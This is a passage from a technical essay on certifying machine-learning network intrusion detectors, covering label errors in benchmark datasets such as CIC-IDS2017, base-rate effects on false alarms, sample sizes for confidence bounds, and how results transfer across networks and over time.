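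None of this is visible in the average over all flows, which was 0.99 before and after, because benign traffic and a few huge attack classes dominate it. Pekar and Jozsa likewise found that a random forest scored highly on all five versions of the dataset they compared. They see this as evidence of the model's resilience, but also warn that high scores can hide flawed data. The warning matters more for an assessor, because if a score barely changes when a quarter of the flows are debris, a high score is no evidence that the data are sound.

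Engelen and colleagues also made a debatable choice. They relabelled attack flows in which the attacker sent no data as "attempted" and counted them as benign in their tests. (Their results table lists 447,362 attempted flows, which looks like an error because it exactly matches the drop in benign flows, while the attack classes lost only about 9,100 flows at this step.) They reason that a detector that judges each flow separately cannot identify an empty connection as part of an attack. But an IDS is supposed to report attempted attacks as well as successful ones, and a security team might want an alert about an infected computer that keeps trying to reach its controller. Under the corrected labels, that alert counts as a false positive. Reporting attempted attacks separately would be fairer.

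### What correction cannot repair

Relabelling cannot make a failed attack succeed. The corrected dataset still has 158,469 Hulk flows, 37% of all its attack flows.

Relabelling also cannot add a second campaign for an attack that was recorded only once. Flows from one attack campaign resemble one another closely, so a random split puts near-copies in both the training and the test data. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, avoids this by holding out entire campaigns. That requires at least two campaigns of each type, but many attacks in CIC-IDS2017 ran on only one day, so Campos had to merge similar attacks into broader classes or leave them out.

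Researchers also disagree about what the correct flows are. Engelen and colleagues changed CICFlowMeter to follow the TCP specification. Pekar and Jozsa object that commercial tools typically end a flow at the first FIN, so the corrected flows look less like those in a real product. The repaired program also kept updating some flows after they should have ended, and a few contain more than 100 closing packets. The choice of rule makes a large difference to the number of flows. For Wednesday's traffic, Pekar and Jozsa list 491,006 flows in Engelen's release and 865,413 in one of their own.

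A detection rate "on CIC-IDS2017" is therefore ambiguous unless the tester names the release. For certification, it is safest to give the product the original packets and let it build its own flows. The assessor then has to transfer the labels from the packets to those flows, which takes considerable work.

### Six design flaws in seven datasets

CIC-IDS2017 has attracted the most scrutiny, but its problems are common in other datasets too. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) examined more than 65 attack classes in seven datasets. They grouped the flows in each class by destination port and by the number of bytes sent and received, then read the packets of an example flow from each group. They describe six recurring flaws.

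| Flaw | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | The label does not match what the flow does | Ordinary page requests labelled as SQL injection in CIC-IDS2017 |
| Unclear ground truth | The labels follow no clear rule, and background services often count as attacks | Name lookups make up 55% of the working flows in ToN-IoT's denial-of-service class |
| Highly dependent features | A feature identifies attacks because of how the makers built the test bed | Protocol and time-to-live values separate attacks from benign traffic with 98% accuracy in UNSW-NB15 |
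| Poor data diversity | A tool repeats one attack with the same settings | A basic scan produced 97.8% of the malicious flows in one CTU-13 scenario |
| Traffic collapse | A configuration mistake makes the attack fail and leaves almost identical flows | Password guessing against a closed port in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
| Artificial diversity | Network faults make identical attacks look different | More than 34% of TCP packets in Bot-IoT are retransmissions, against a usual maximum of about 3% |

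The time-to-live value is a counter in the packet header whose starting point depends on the operating system. In UNSW-NB15 the attacked machines ran a different mix of systems from the machines that received benign traffic, so a model could tell them apart without learning anything about attacks. (The same flaw undermines a published test of evasion attacks on this dataset.)

Flood and colleagues then reviewed 38 papers that had used the datasets, most of them from leading security conferences. In all but a few, they found no sign that the researchers had examined the packets. None of the papers mentioned that some of the attacks had failed.

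Flood and colleagues acknowledge that some of these judgements are subjective, and they did not ask the datasets' makers to confirm the findings. A flaw also doesn't make a dataset useless for every purpose. But when the team applied its automatic measures to a collection of mostly real datasets from other fields, it found problems only a third as often. This suggests that the flaws come from how researchers build intrusion datasets, and not just from strict criteria.

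### Three features against a neural network

Denial-of-service attacks, among the most common test cases in the 38 papers, show how a design flaw can produce an impressive result. LUCID, a widely cited neural network for detecting these attacks, takes ten features from each of the first several packets in a flow. Flood and colleagues used ten packets, so the network received 100 numbers per flow.

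A random forest trained for comparison on three numbers (total TCP size, total packet size and flow duration) matched LUCID's accuracy of 0.997 on the denial-of-service traffic in CIC-IDS2017. LUCID detected 99.88% of attack flows and the random forest 99.85%.

Every denial-of-service attack in the dataset requested the same web page, the default page of the Apache web server. In 97% of the attack flows, the server's response was within 1% of 11,595 bytes, and no benign flow had a response of that size. A model could therefore score almost perfectly by checking only the response size, but it would fail if an attacker requested another page.

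Most of the remaining errors came from connections that had never opened properly. When Flood and colleagues removed these connections, the random forest made no mistakes. The errors had made the task look harder than it was. A score of 99.7% suggests a difficult problem nearly solved, but people would have been suspicious of 100% from three features.

LUCID may still work well on other networks, but Flood and colleagues say they cannot judge this. Their result concerns the test, which could not show any benefit from the more complex model. New data can help, as the attack flows became much less alike when they generated Hulk traffic for 60 combinations of page size and network speed.

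### Label errors as a limit on measurement

Labelling errors worsen the score of even a perfect detector. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000,000 flows labelled benign, but 1,000 of them are attacks. A perfect detector raises an alert on those 1,000 and no others, so the tester counts 1,000 false positives and reports a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The true rate is zero, but any detector that catches all the attacks will show a rate of at least 0.1% on this test.

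Labelling errors can give a worse detector a better score. Suppose a second detector misses 500 of the mislabelled attacks, flags the other 500, and raises 300 genuine false alarms. The tester counts 500 + 300 = 800 false positives and reports a false-positive rate of 0.08%. A buyer who compared the two results would choose the detector that misses attacks. The same can happen when a vendor trains a model on data with the same labelling mistakes, because the model learns not to flag those attacks.

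This limit can be much higher than 0.1%. Engelen's release labels about 360,000 flows from the Thursday as benign, but roughly 64,000 of these appear to be the port scans that Lanvin and colleagues identified. A perfect detector would therefore have a measured false-positive rate of about 18% for that day and 4% for the whole week, so no one could use those labels to confirm a vendor's claim of 1%.

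Errors in the attack labels limit the detection rate in the same way. After Engelen and colleagues repaired the flows, 2,208 still carried the botnet label, but only 738 of them contained data from the attacker. A detector that alerted only on those 738 would have a detection rate of 33% under the old labels.

An assessor should therefore estimate the label error before quoting any rate. To support a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the benign data would need fewer than one hidden attack in 10,000 flows, and preferably far fewer. Alternatively, the assessor can inspect the alerts. In the example with a perfect detector, the assessor would examine 1,000 flows instead of a million and find that all of them were attacks. Inspection removes the false positives caused by wrong labels, but it can't reveal attacks that both the labels and the detector missed.

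### Checks an assessor could run

The easiest check is for the assessor to request the dataset's provenance records, which include the packet recordings, the attack tools and their settings, the addresses and times of each attack, the program that built the flows and the labelling rules. These would show whether every attack targets one page, or whether the dataset's maker labelled entire recordings at once. Labelling entire recordings is common. Garcia and Valeros (2023), in *Towards a better labeling process for network security datasets*, reviewed 36 datasets and found labels on individual flows in only 11. In another 21, the labels were in file names, directory names or documentation. The remaining four had no usable labels.

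Labelling a whole recording as malicious is risky because an infected computer also sends plenty of harmless traffic. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives an extreme example, a set of 22 recordings of malware that contacts its controller through name lookups. Only 1,611 of the 1,072,347 flows are attacks, so labelling every flow as malicious would make more than 99.8% of the labels wrong.

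Provenance also matters because a vendor may have trained the product on the same flows from a public dataset that the assessor plans to use. But a dataset's documents describe what its makers intended to do, and they can be inaccurate. Engelen and colleagues found that even the published attack times for CIC-IDS2017 were imprecise.

A packet-level label audit finds labelling errors that the documents don't reveal. The assessor picks flows from every attack class, finds the corresponding packets and checks whether they show the attack and whether it reached a working service. Grouping similar flows first, as Flood and colleagues did, reduces the work from tens of thousands of flows to a manageable number of groups. Such an audit would have revealed the refused botnet connections and the attacks on closed ports.

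Benign labels are harder to audit, because hidden attacks may be rare. If one in 1,000 flows labelled benign is an attack, a random sample of 500 will contain no attacks about 60% of the time. Auditors can find errors more efficiently by inspecting the benign-labelled flows that involve an attacker's address or that several different detectors flag. Large corrections still remain uncertain. *X-WAD* (2026) reports that about 13.8% of SR-BH2020, a dataset of web attacks, was mislabelled, but only a subset of the new labels could be checked by hand.

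The assessor can search for duplicates automatically. Repeated packets point to a recording fault, while identical flows in the training and test data mean that a model can score well by memorising them. When identical flows have different labels, no model can classify them all correctly. Zaro removed 384,774 of the 2,099,971 flows (18%) in Liu's corrected release for these last two reasons. Only 7,695 distinct port-scan flows remained, compared with about 159,000 port-scan flows in Engelen's release, partly because Zaro had dropped the port numbers, which made probes of different ports identical.

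Some duplicates are genuine traffic, because a flood attack consists of nearly identical connections. Deleting them changes the mix of traffic in the test data, so the assessor should probably report results with and without duplicates. A search for exact copies also misses flows that differ by a millisecond, so it is useful to measure similarity as well.

Finally, a single-feature baseline shows whether the test is too easy. The assessor trains a small model on one feature at a time and records the best score for each attack class. Flood and colleagues were able to test 12 classes of CIC-IDS2017 this way, and in nine of them a single feature was enough for an F1 of at least 0.96. A score of 0.99 on such a class is therefore weak evidence of the quality of a vendor's more elaborate model.

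A high score from one feature can be legitimate, since some attacks are easy to recognise. The assessor has to ask whether the feature is related to how the attack works. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the initial TCP window size, a setting for how much data a computer will accept at once, identifies Hulk attacks almost perfectly. In CIC-IDS2017, a model trained on the same feature identified no Hulk flows, so the feature evidently reflected the test bed. The assessor should also try small groups of features, because a group of three revealed the web-page flaw in the LUCID comparison.

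## Error rates, false alarms and sample sizes

Suppose a detector catches 99% of the attack flows in a correctly labelled test set and flags 1% of the benign ones. On a live network, almost all of its alerts would be false, because real attacks are so rare.

### From error rates to alerts

A company's network might carry 10 million flows a day, 100 of them malicious. A detector that catches 99 of the 100 but also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless flows would raise 99,999 false alarms a day. Only about one alert in 1,000 would be real. If an analyst needs five minutes per alert, checking one day's alerts would take more than 1,000 eight-hour shifts.

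The general formula is Bayes' theorem. Let *d* be the detection rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the base rate, which is the share of all flows that are malicious (here 1 in 100,000). Then:

share of alerts that are real = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

Researchers usually call this share precision. For the same company and a detection rate of 99%, it changes with the false-positive rate as follows:

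| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 91% |

Raising the detection rate to a perfect 100% would add one real alert a day and leave the picture unchanged.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) argues that when intrusions are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most alerts false. Its example is a small site that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 1 in 50,000. Even a detector that flagged every intrusion record would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. In the few test results published at the time, the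 anomaly detectors missed the 1 in 100,000 requirement by at least a factor of ten, while some other systems came close.

Axelsson's claim that operators would stop trusting a detector with many false alarms had less support. He knew of no experiments on intrusion detection and relied on studies of staff in power stations and paper mills. Later evidence is consistent with his claim. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people practised on simulated alerts and then judged a new set. People whose practice alerts were 52% real caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms than those whose practice alerts were 12% real.

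The base rate is usually a guess, and Axelsson admitted that his was subjective. An assessor can calculate the share of alerts that are real for several plausible base rates. The number of false alarms depends on the volume of traffic, which the buyer can measure, and hardly at all on the base rate. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) calculates the number of false alarms for industrial networks, using 340 decisions a second, the flow rate measured on its test bed. One of its neural networks raised five false alarms on 242,315 benign samples, which appears in the results table as a false-positive rate of 0.00%. At 340 decisions a second, five in 242,315 comes to about 600 false alarms a day.

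### Scores that hide the problem

Accuracy is the share of all flows that a detector classifies correctly. The detector in the example has an accuracy of 99%, but one that never raises an alert would score 99.999%, because it would misclassify only 100 flows in 10 million. In *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, Brabec and Machlica (2018) report finding several papers whose proposed method was less accurate than such a detector.

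F1 includes precision, so it depends on the share of attacks in the test traffic. At the same threshold, the example detector has an F1 of 0.99 when half the test flows are attacks and 0.002 with the company's real mix of traffic. Test sets often contain far too high a share of attacks, because their makers keep every attack sample and discard some of the plentiful benign traffic.

Brabec and Machlica give a formula for adjusting precision to a realistic base rate, which amounts to applying Bayes' theorem to the measured detection and false-positive rates. In the earlier example of a test with 900 true alerts and 400 false ones, 69% of the alerts are real. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, 0.09% would be real.

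A detector with a high area under the ROC curve (AUC) can still miss every attack at low false-positive rates. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that a random attack flow scores higher than a random benign one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. If 1% of benign flows score higher than every attack and the other 99% score lower, the AUC is 0.99, but the detector catches no attacks at any false-positive rate below 1%.

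Brabec and Machlica argue that network intrusion detection needs a false-positive rate of at most 0.01%, which makes 99.99% of the area under the ROC curve irrelevant. They show two curves in which the detector with the larger total area performs worse in the relevant range. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point with artificial data containing one attack per 100 benign samples. The ROC curve looks excellent, but the precision is too low for many uses.

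AUC is useful for comparing how well two methods rank alerts when nobody knows how many alerts the buyer can review. But a certificate describes a product that runs at a particular threshold, so the assessor should fix that threshold before the test and report both error rates there. If buyers have different needs, the vendor can name two or three thresholds in advance.

Published results often don't let readers work out both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. In *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) tried to recover both rates from 21 articles on intrusion detectors that use quantum computing. They could not get the full text of six, and could plot results from only five. In one of those five, the quantum model had a false-positive rate of 3.3%, compared with 6.9% for a random forest,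 and a slightly lower detection rate, 93.7% compared with 94.0%. Many buyers would accept that trade-off, but they need both rates for both models to recognize it.

### How many flows a claim needs

A detector that makes no mistakes on a small test may still have a substantial error rate. Statisticians handle this with a confidence bound. For a one-sided 95% upper bound, they find the error rate *p* at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability of only 5%. If the detector made *x* errors on *n* independent samples, the exact bound, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the *p* that solves:

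P(*x* or fewer errors in *n* samples, each with error probability *p*) = 0.05

With no errors, the left side is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For large *n* this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This shortcut is called the rule of three. If nothing went wrong in *n* trials, the error rate is probably below 3/*n*.

For example, Zaro's cleaned data left only 32 web-attack flows for testing. If a detector catches all 32, the lower bound on its detection rate is 0.05^(1/32), or 91%. With one miss, the bound drops to 86%. To support a claim of "at least 99%", the detector would have to catch 299 independent attack flows without a miss.

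Claims of low false-positive rates require much larger samples. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues calculate that, with no false alarms, supporting a rate below 1% takes at least 299 benign flows, a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995, and a rate below 0.01% takes 29,956. Axelsson's rate of 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 flows. In one of the articles they examined, a detector raised two false alarms on 442 benign samples. The measured rate was 0.45%, but the upper bound on the true rate was 1.4%, so the test could not support even a claim that the rate was below 1%.

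Demanding zero false alarms is also hard on good products. Suppose a detector's true false-positive rate is 1 in 200,000, twice as good as required. In 300,000 benign flows it will raise 1.5 false alarms on average, and it has only a 22% chance of raising none. A larger test can allow a few:

| False alarms allowed | Benign flows needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
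| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 1,051,000 |
| 10 | 1,696,000 |

With 1.7 million flows and ten false alarms allowed, the same detector would pass about three times in four. An assessor has to choose both numbers before the test, because adding traffic until the result looks good would invalidate the bound.

These bounds account only for chance in the choice of samples. They assume correct labels, and they don't cover traffic that differs from the test traffic.

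### Why 5,000 flows may count as 55

The binomial calculation also assumes independent samples, but flows are rarely independent. A password-guessing tool opens hundreds of nearly identical connections, and a detector that recognises one will probably recognise the rest. In benign traffic, one backup server with an odd schedule can cause thousands of false alarms or none.

Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. If a sample consists of groups of *m* members each, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two members of the same group, the sample carries as much information as a smaller independent sample. The factor by which it shrinks is the design effect:

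design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Suppose a test contains 50 attack sessions of 100 flows each, with a correlation of 0.9. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.9 = 90.1, so the 5,000 flows are worth about 55 independent ones. If the detector catches all 5,000, the naive lower bound on its detection rate is 99.94%. With 55 flows, it is about 95%. (This is an approximation, since the exact bound was not designed for fractional or "effective" samples.)

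Even a weak correlation between flows from the same computer greatly reduces the effective sample size when each computer contributes many flows. For example, if 30 computers each contribute 10,000 benign flows with a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is about 101, so the 300,000 flows are equivalent to about 2,970 independent ones. A test with no false alarms would then give an upper bound of about 0.1% on the false-alarm rate, instead of the 0.001% that 300,000 independent flows would give.

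An assessor usually doesn't know ρ. It can't be estimated from a test in which the system made no errors, because the outcomes don't vary, and Fernández-Barrios and colleagues note that it can't be estimated from published totals either. Test records should therefore identify the session and computer behind each flow. The cautious choice is to assume that ρ is 1 and count groups instead of flows. The groups may have to be larger than sessions, because 50 sessions from one run of one tool with the same settings are closer to one attack than to 50.

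Assessors should therefore spend their testing budget on running the attack again with different tools and targets. These runs are expensive, but they provide much more information than another 10,000 flows from the same attack, which cost almost nothing to record but add almost no evidence.

### Choosing the threshold or the model on the test data

A vendor can also spoil a large, independent sample by using it to make decisions. Suppose a vendor trains 20 models, each with a true detection rate of 90%, tests them all on the same 100 independent attack flows and reports the best score. If the models' errors are unrelated, that score will average about 95% through luck alone. Models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so luck usually inflates the best score by less than this.

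Testing several models also makes it more likely that at least one confidence bound is wrong. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so with 20 independent bounds the chance of at least one error can reach 64%. The assessor can compensate by requiring 99.75% confidence for each model. This roughly doubles the minimum sample needed to show a false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000, to 600,000 benign flows without an alarm. Requiring the vendor to submit one model is much easier than collecting the larger sample.

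Choosing the threshold on the test data causes the same kind of bias. Arp and colleagues list it among ten common pitfalls in security research, and all 30 papers they reviewed from leading conferences had at least three of them. They warn that a threshold picked from the test curve may be hard to reproduce in practice because real traffic is so varied. They recommend choosing the model and threshold on a separate validation set. Zaro did this, and on new benign flows from the same recordings the false-positive rate stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the 1% target.

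The validation set used to choose the threshold also has to be large. With 20,000 benign flows, a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate has 200 flows above it, which is enough to place it fairly accurately. A threshold for a rate of 1 in 100,000 would have only 0.2 flows above it on average, so the same set is almost no help in placing it.

A vendor that fails certification, adjusts its detection threshold and retakes the same test is tuning its system on the assessor's data, even if it never sees the traffic. The assessor should therefore hold back some traffic for repeat tests.

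### False alarms in security operations centres

Many organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that reviews alerts and responds to attacks. Estimates of its workload vary widely. According to *From Hype to ROI* (2026), the median organisation receives about 100 alerts a day and the largest approach 1,000, but other reports give figures well above 10,000, and no standard benchmark exists. Part of the difference probably comes from whether people count alerts before or after filtering.

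The most detailed measurement comes from Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* They analysed 115.6 million network alerts from the nine-person SOC of an American supercomputing centre, recorded between 2018 and 2022, and compared them with the centre's own investigations of successful attacks. The SOC received about 135,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020, after it had begun to block some attackers automatically. For the second period, the team sorted the alerts by cause:

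| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches a rule but has a harmless explanation. In this SOC, 2.7 million of them came from security tests the centre had commissioned, and 2.6 million reported logging failures. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic found something similar when they surveyed 20 SOC staff and questioned 21 in a further qualitative study. The staff complained of many false positives but attributed most to benign triggers.

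At least 27% of the alerts correctly reported attempted attacks, so it would be wrong to read the table as a precision of 0.01%. An analyst may still not want to see these alerts, since most were for routine scans that the centre had already blocked. Counting attempts as attacks changes the precision by a factor of more than 3,000, so a certificate that includes a precision figure has to define what counts as an attack.

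The 0.01% is also fragile because the 1,114 alerts came from just three incidents, so in the terms of the previous calculation the sample size is three. The attack on one database server set off 1,101 of the alerts, mostly because the attacker then used the server to try to log in to other machines. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that one research centre with an unusually open network can't represent all SOCs. Its alerts also came from hand-written rules, so the study describes the environment a learned detector would enter, not how such a detector would perform.

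Four of the 11 successful attacks during the four years set off no network alerts. Even for the database server, the alerts began only after the attacker had gained access.

### Counting incidents instead of flows

Defenders of detectors that raise many false alarms reply that the number of cases reaching an analyst matters more than the number of false alarms per flow, because software first groups related alerts, discards known harmless ones and ranks the rest. Axelsson's calculation treats ten audit records as one event, though he conceded that a more careful study would use different units for different attacks.

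The choice of unit for counting detections can considerably improve a detector's measured performance. A port scan may produce thousands of flows, but an analyst needs only one alert about it. A detector that flags 10% of the flows in every scan has a detection rate of 10% by flow and 100% by scan. One that flags all the flows in a tenth of scans would have the same detection rate by flow but miss 90% of the scans.

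False alarms behave the same way. Suppose the company with 10 million flows a day has 2,000 computers, each responsible for 5,000 flows. At a false-positive rate of 1%, each computer causes an average of 50 false alarms a day. If the alarms are spread evenly, grouping them by computer still leaves 2,000 cases a day. If the same number of alarms all come from 40 computers, grouping them leaves 40 cases a day, which a small team could handle.

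Alert ranking is harder to evaluate. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested a method that gives an alert more weight if, for example, several different rules fire on the same computer within an hour. Some SOCs had anecdotally reported large benefits from such methods, including one whose false positives fell from 78% to 48%. Across eight sets of alerts, seven of them from test beds, the best combination reached an average AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.72 for sorting by severity alone.

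That is a real improvement, but it may not carry over to a live SOC. The method ranks each alert using the alerts before and after it. When it could use only earlier alerts, as an analyst working in real time must, the average fell to 0.75. The share of real alerts in the eight sets ranged from about 0.5% to 98%. Uetz and colleagues left out a ninth set, in which two of 130,000 alerts were real, because results based on two cases would have been too unstable. The decision is understandable, but that set came closest to the conditions in Axelsson's argument.

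Grouping alerts can also discard evidence. The supercomputing centre's monitoring software merged many scan alerts into summaries that omitted the computers under attack. Yang and colleagues could initially identify the targets for only about half of the alerts, and had to recover others from separate connection logs, which the centre deletes after two years.

For a certificate, it makes sense to report errors both by flow and by the case shown to an analyst. If the product groups flagged flows into cases, the test should include that step. If the buyer's other software does the grouping, the vendor can't take credit for it. Buyers can most directly use the number of false cases per day on a network of stated size and type. The rule of three also applies here, so an assessor needs about three months of benign traffic with no false cases to support a claim of fewer than one a month.

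## Tests on other networks, later traffic and unseen attacks

A confidence bound applies only to traffic that resembles the test traffic. The buyer's network will have different users and machines, traffic will change after the test, and some attackers will use methods that no one has recorded. An assessor can measure the effect of each difference by choosing training and test data that differ in the same way.

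### Four ways to split the data

Suppose an assessor has recordings of several attacks and plenty of benign traffic from two networks over six months. In a random split, the assessor shuffles the flows and sets some aside for the test. In a temporal split, the assessor trains the model on the earlier months and tests it on the later ones. In a cross-dataset test, the assessor trains the model on one network's traffic and tests it on the other's. To test a held-out attack family, the assessor removes one type of attack, such as port scans, from the training data and tests the model on it.

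| Split | What is new in the test | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Random flows | Only the individual flows | The model can separate these recorded attacks from this benign traffic |
| Later time | Later traffic on the same network | The error rates held for a stated period after training |
| Another network | Users, machines, layout and often the attack tools | The error rates held on the networks named |
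| Held-out attack family | One type of attack | The model detects this share of that family without having trained on it |

A detector that does well on one of these tests, whether on another network, later traffic or unseen attacks, won't necessarily do well on the others. For example, it might work well on a second network but miss every port scan because its training data contained none.

Published studies often split their data at random, which puts near-identical flows from one attack in both the training and test sets. Campos measured how much this inflates a detector's scores. On the original CIC-IDS2017, the best F1 for telling attacks from benign traffic was 0.997 with a random split. When Campos held out whole attack campaigns, it fell to 0.596, with a detection rate of 47%. Holding out campaigns on the corrected release gave an F1 of 0.949 and a detection rate of 91%, so errors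 in the original data seem to account for much of the drop.

CIC-IDS2017 includes only one run of most tools, so a held-out campaign often used a tool or protocol that was absent from the training data. For example, Campos treated password guessing over SSH and over FTP as two campaigns of one attack. On the original data, a model that classified traffic by attack type labelled only 0.5% of these flows correctly, even though the same program had produced both campaigns.

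Splitting one dataset also can't reveal a flaw present throughout it. Campos's random forest kept a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on attacks and benign traffic) of 99.3% on UNSW-NB15 with whole recording periods held out. But the protocol and time-to-live values that give attacks away in that dataset would help a model just as much in a later recording, and they probably wouldn't help on another network.

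An assessor can test a finished product on later traffic or on another network, but the product has already trained on every attack its vendor collected. To test on a held-out attack family, the vendor has to train a separate model without that family, and the result then applies to the vendor's training method, not the model on sale. The assessor can instead test the product on attacks that the vendor declares were not in its training data, but this requires honest records of that data.

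### Moving a detector to another network

The same activity can produce different flows on two networks. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022), in *The Cross-Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, give the example of a 100-megabyte file transfer, which takes 8 seconds at 100 megabits a second and 800 seconds at 1 megabit a second. If one organisation's software ends every flow after 10 seconds and another's after one second, the 8-second transfer produces one flow on the first network and eight on the second.

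Apruzzese and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of detectors on attacks from other networks. They reduced six datasets to a small set of shared features and trained a separate random forest for each type of attack. The detectors matched published results on attacks from the network they were trained on, with F1 scores of about 0.99 in many cases, but they missed most attacks from other networks. For detectors trained on the botnets in CTU-13, F1 scores fell by about 20% on botnets from other datasets and reached only 0.38 on denial-of-service attacks.

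These figures probably overstate performance. For each unfamiliar attack, the team picked the random forest that did best on a labelled sample of that attack, which would be impossible if the attack were unknown. The benign traffic always came from the home network, so the experiment doesn't measure false alarms on other networks. Apruzzese and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they think networks differ so much that they advise against moving a trained model from one to another.

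They recommend borrowing attack samples instead. When they added attacks from the other datasets to the training data, the CTU-13 system's F1 returned to 0.99. However, all the borrowed attacks came from one set of networks and all the benign traffic from another, so a model could score well just by telling the networks apart. The team checked the detectors for one botnet for signs of this. Those detectors relied on different features in different networks, and the team could not rule the problem out. They suggest that a network's owner infect some of its own machines and check whether the detector flags them.

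Newer studies have also taken the benign traffic from a different network, and the results are much worse. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) trained a decision tree and three small neural networks on traffic from an industrial test bed, Edge-IIoTset, then tested them unchanged on two other networks. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the paper's precision, accuracy and detection rates.

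| Test network | F1 | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset (home) | 0.97 | 95% | under 1% |
| Gotham 2025 | 0.18–0.28 | 46–61% | 34–56% |
| WUSTL-IIoT-2021 | 0.09–0.13 | 67–98% | 98–99% |

On the third network the decision tree detected 98% of attacks, but only because it raised an alert on nearly everything.

Hakim and colleagues traced the failure to one kind of feature, port ranges. They had replaced exact port numbers with broad ranges because models tend to memorise ports, but the models then relied on the ranges. The decision tree's most influential feature was the absence of a destination port, which applied to 40.5% of attack traffic on the training network and to less than 0.5% on either of the other networks.

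Part of the drop comes from the experiment's design. The three datasets had so little in common that only 16 yes-or-no features remained, and WUSTL-IIoT-2021 did not record four of those, so the team filled them with zeros. A random forest in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) likewise fell to 38% accuracy when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on ToN-IoT, with seven shared features. A commercial product that computes its own features from packets would not have this limitation.

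Campos's cross-dataset test comes closer to a fair comparison, because CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 share their features and many of their attack tools:

| Training and test data | Model | Detection rate | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, then 2018 | Random forest | 68% | 90% |
| 2017, then 2018 | XGBoost | 24% | 99.6% |
| 2018, then 2017 | Random forest | 40% | 54% |
| 2018, then 2017 | XGBoost | 30% | 26% |

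The drop that Campos describes as sharp is sharp compared with random splits, but the random forest lost little compared with held-out campaigns on the same network. Its F1 on the 2018 data was 0.78 after training on the 2017 data, and at best 0.77 after training on other 2018 campaigns. On the 2017 data, the corresponding scores were 0.46 and 0.52. XGBoost lost a good deal more in both directions. For some models, then, much of the apparent failure to transfer between networks may be a failure to recognise new campaigns on any network.

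Anomaly detectors have the same difficulty. Verkerken (2025), in *Towards Secure and Generalizable Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, tested four of them on these two datasets. According to Campos, the detectors performed well within each dataset but less well across the two.

A vendor may reply that customers can retrain the product on their own traffic, which sometimes works. Adding 14,805 labelled samples from Gotham to the training data raised the F1 of Hakim and colleagues' decision tree from 0.17 to 0.64. One of their neural networks did not improve with any amount of new data they tried. If a product needs local training, the assessor should test it after that training and state how much labelled data the training used.

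The number of networks in the test also matters. Thousands of flows from two networks provide a lot of evidence about those two, but they are still a sample of only two networks. A certificate can list and describe the networks tested, but the results don't establish an error rate for "enterprise networks" in general.

### How quickly results go out of date

The longest measurement of drift covers ten years of traffic from a link between Japan and the United States, recorded for 15 minutes a day. In *Toward a Reliable Evaluation of Machine Learning Schemes for Network-Based Intrusion Detection*, Viegas, Santin and Tedeschi (2023) trained a random forest on traffic from January 2007 and tested it on every later month to the end of 2016. The detection rate fell by 20% after one month and by half after five, and it was 7% in May 2015.

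The exact figures are uncertain because no one knows for sure which of these flows were attacks, and the labels come from a combination of anomaly detectors. If those detectors behaved differently as the traffic changed, the random forest's score would fall even if it detected attacks as well as before. The traffic did change. In September 2011, for instance, someone began scanning the entire internet over this link. Traffic on a busy international link like this one may also change faster than traffic on an office network.

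Viegas and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate some causes of drift. On traffic from a controlled network, a random forest performed well when familiar services carried new content. New services raised its false-positive rate to 13%, and new attacks raised the share of attacks it missed to 68%.

The 13% suggests a gap in the usual data splits. Researchers often hold out an attack family but rarely a benign service, although a company is at least as likely to install new backup software as to face a new type of attack. An assessor could remove one benign service at a time from the training data and count the false alarms that service causes in testing.

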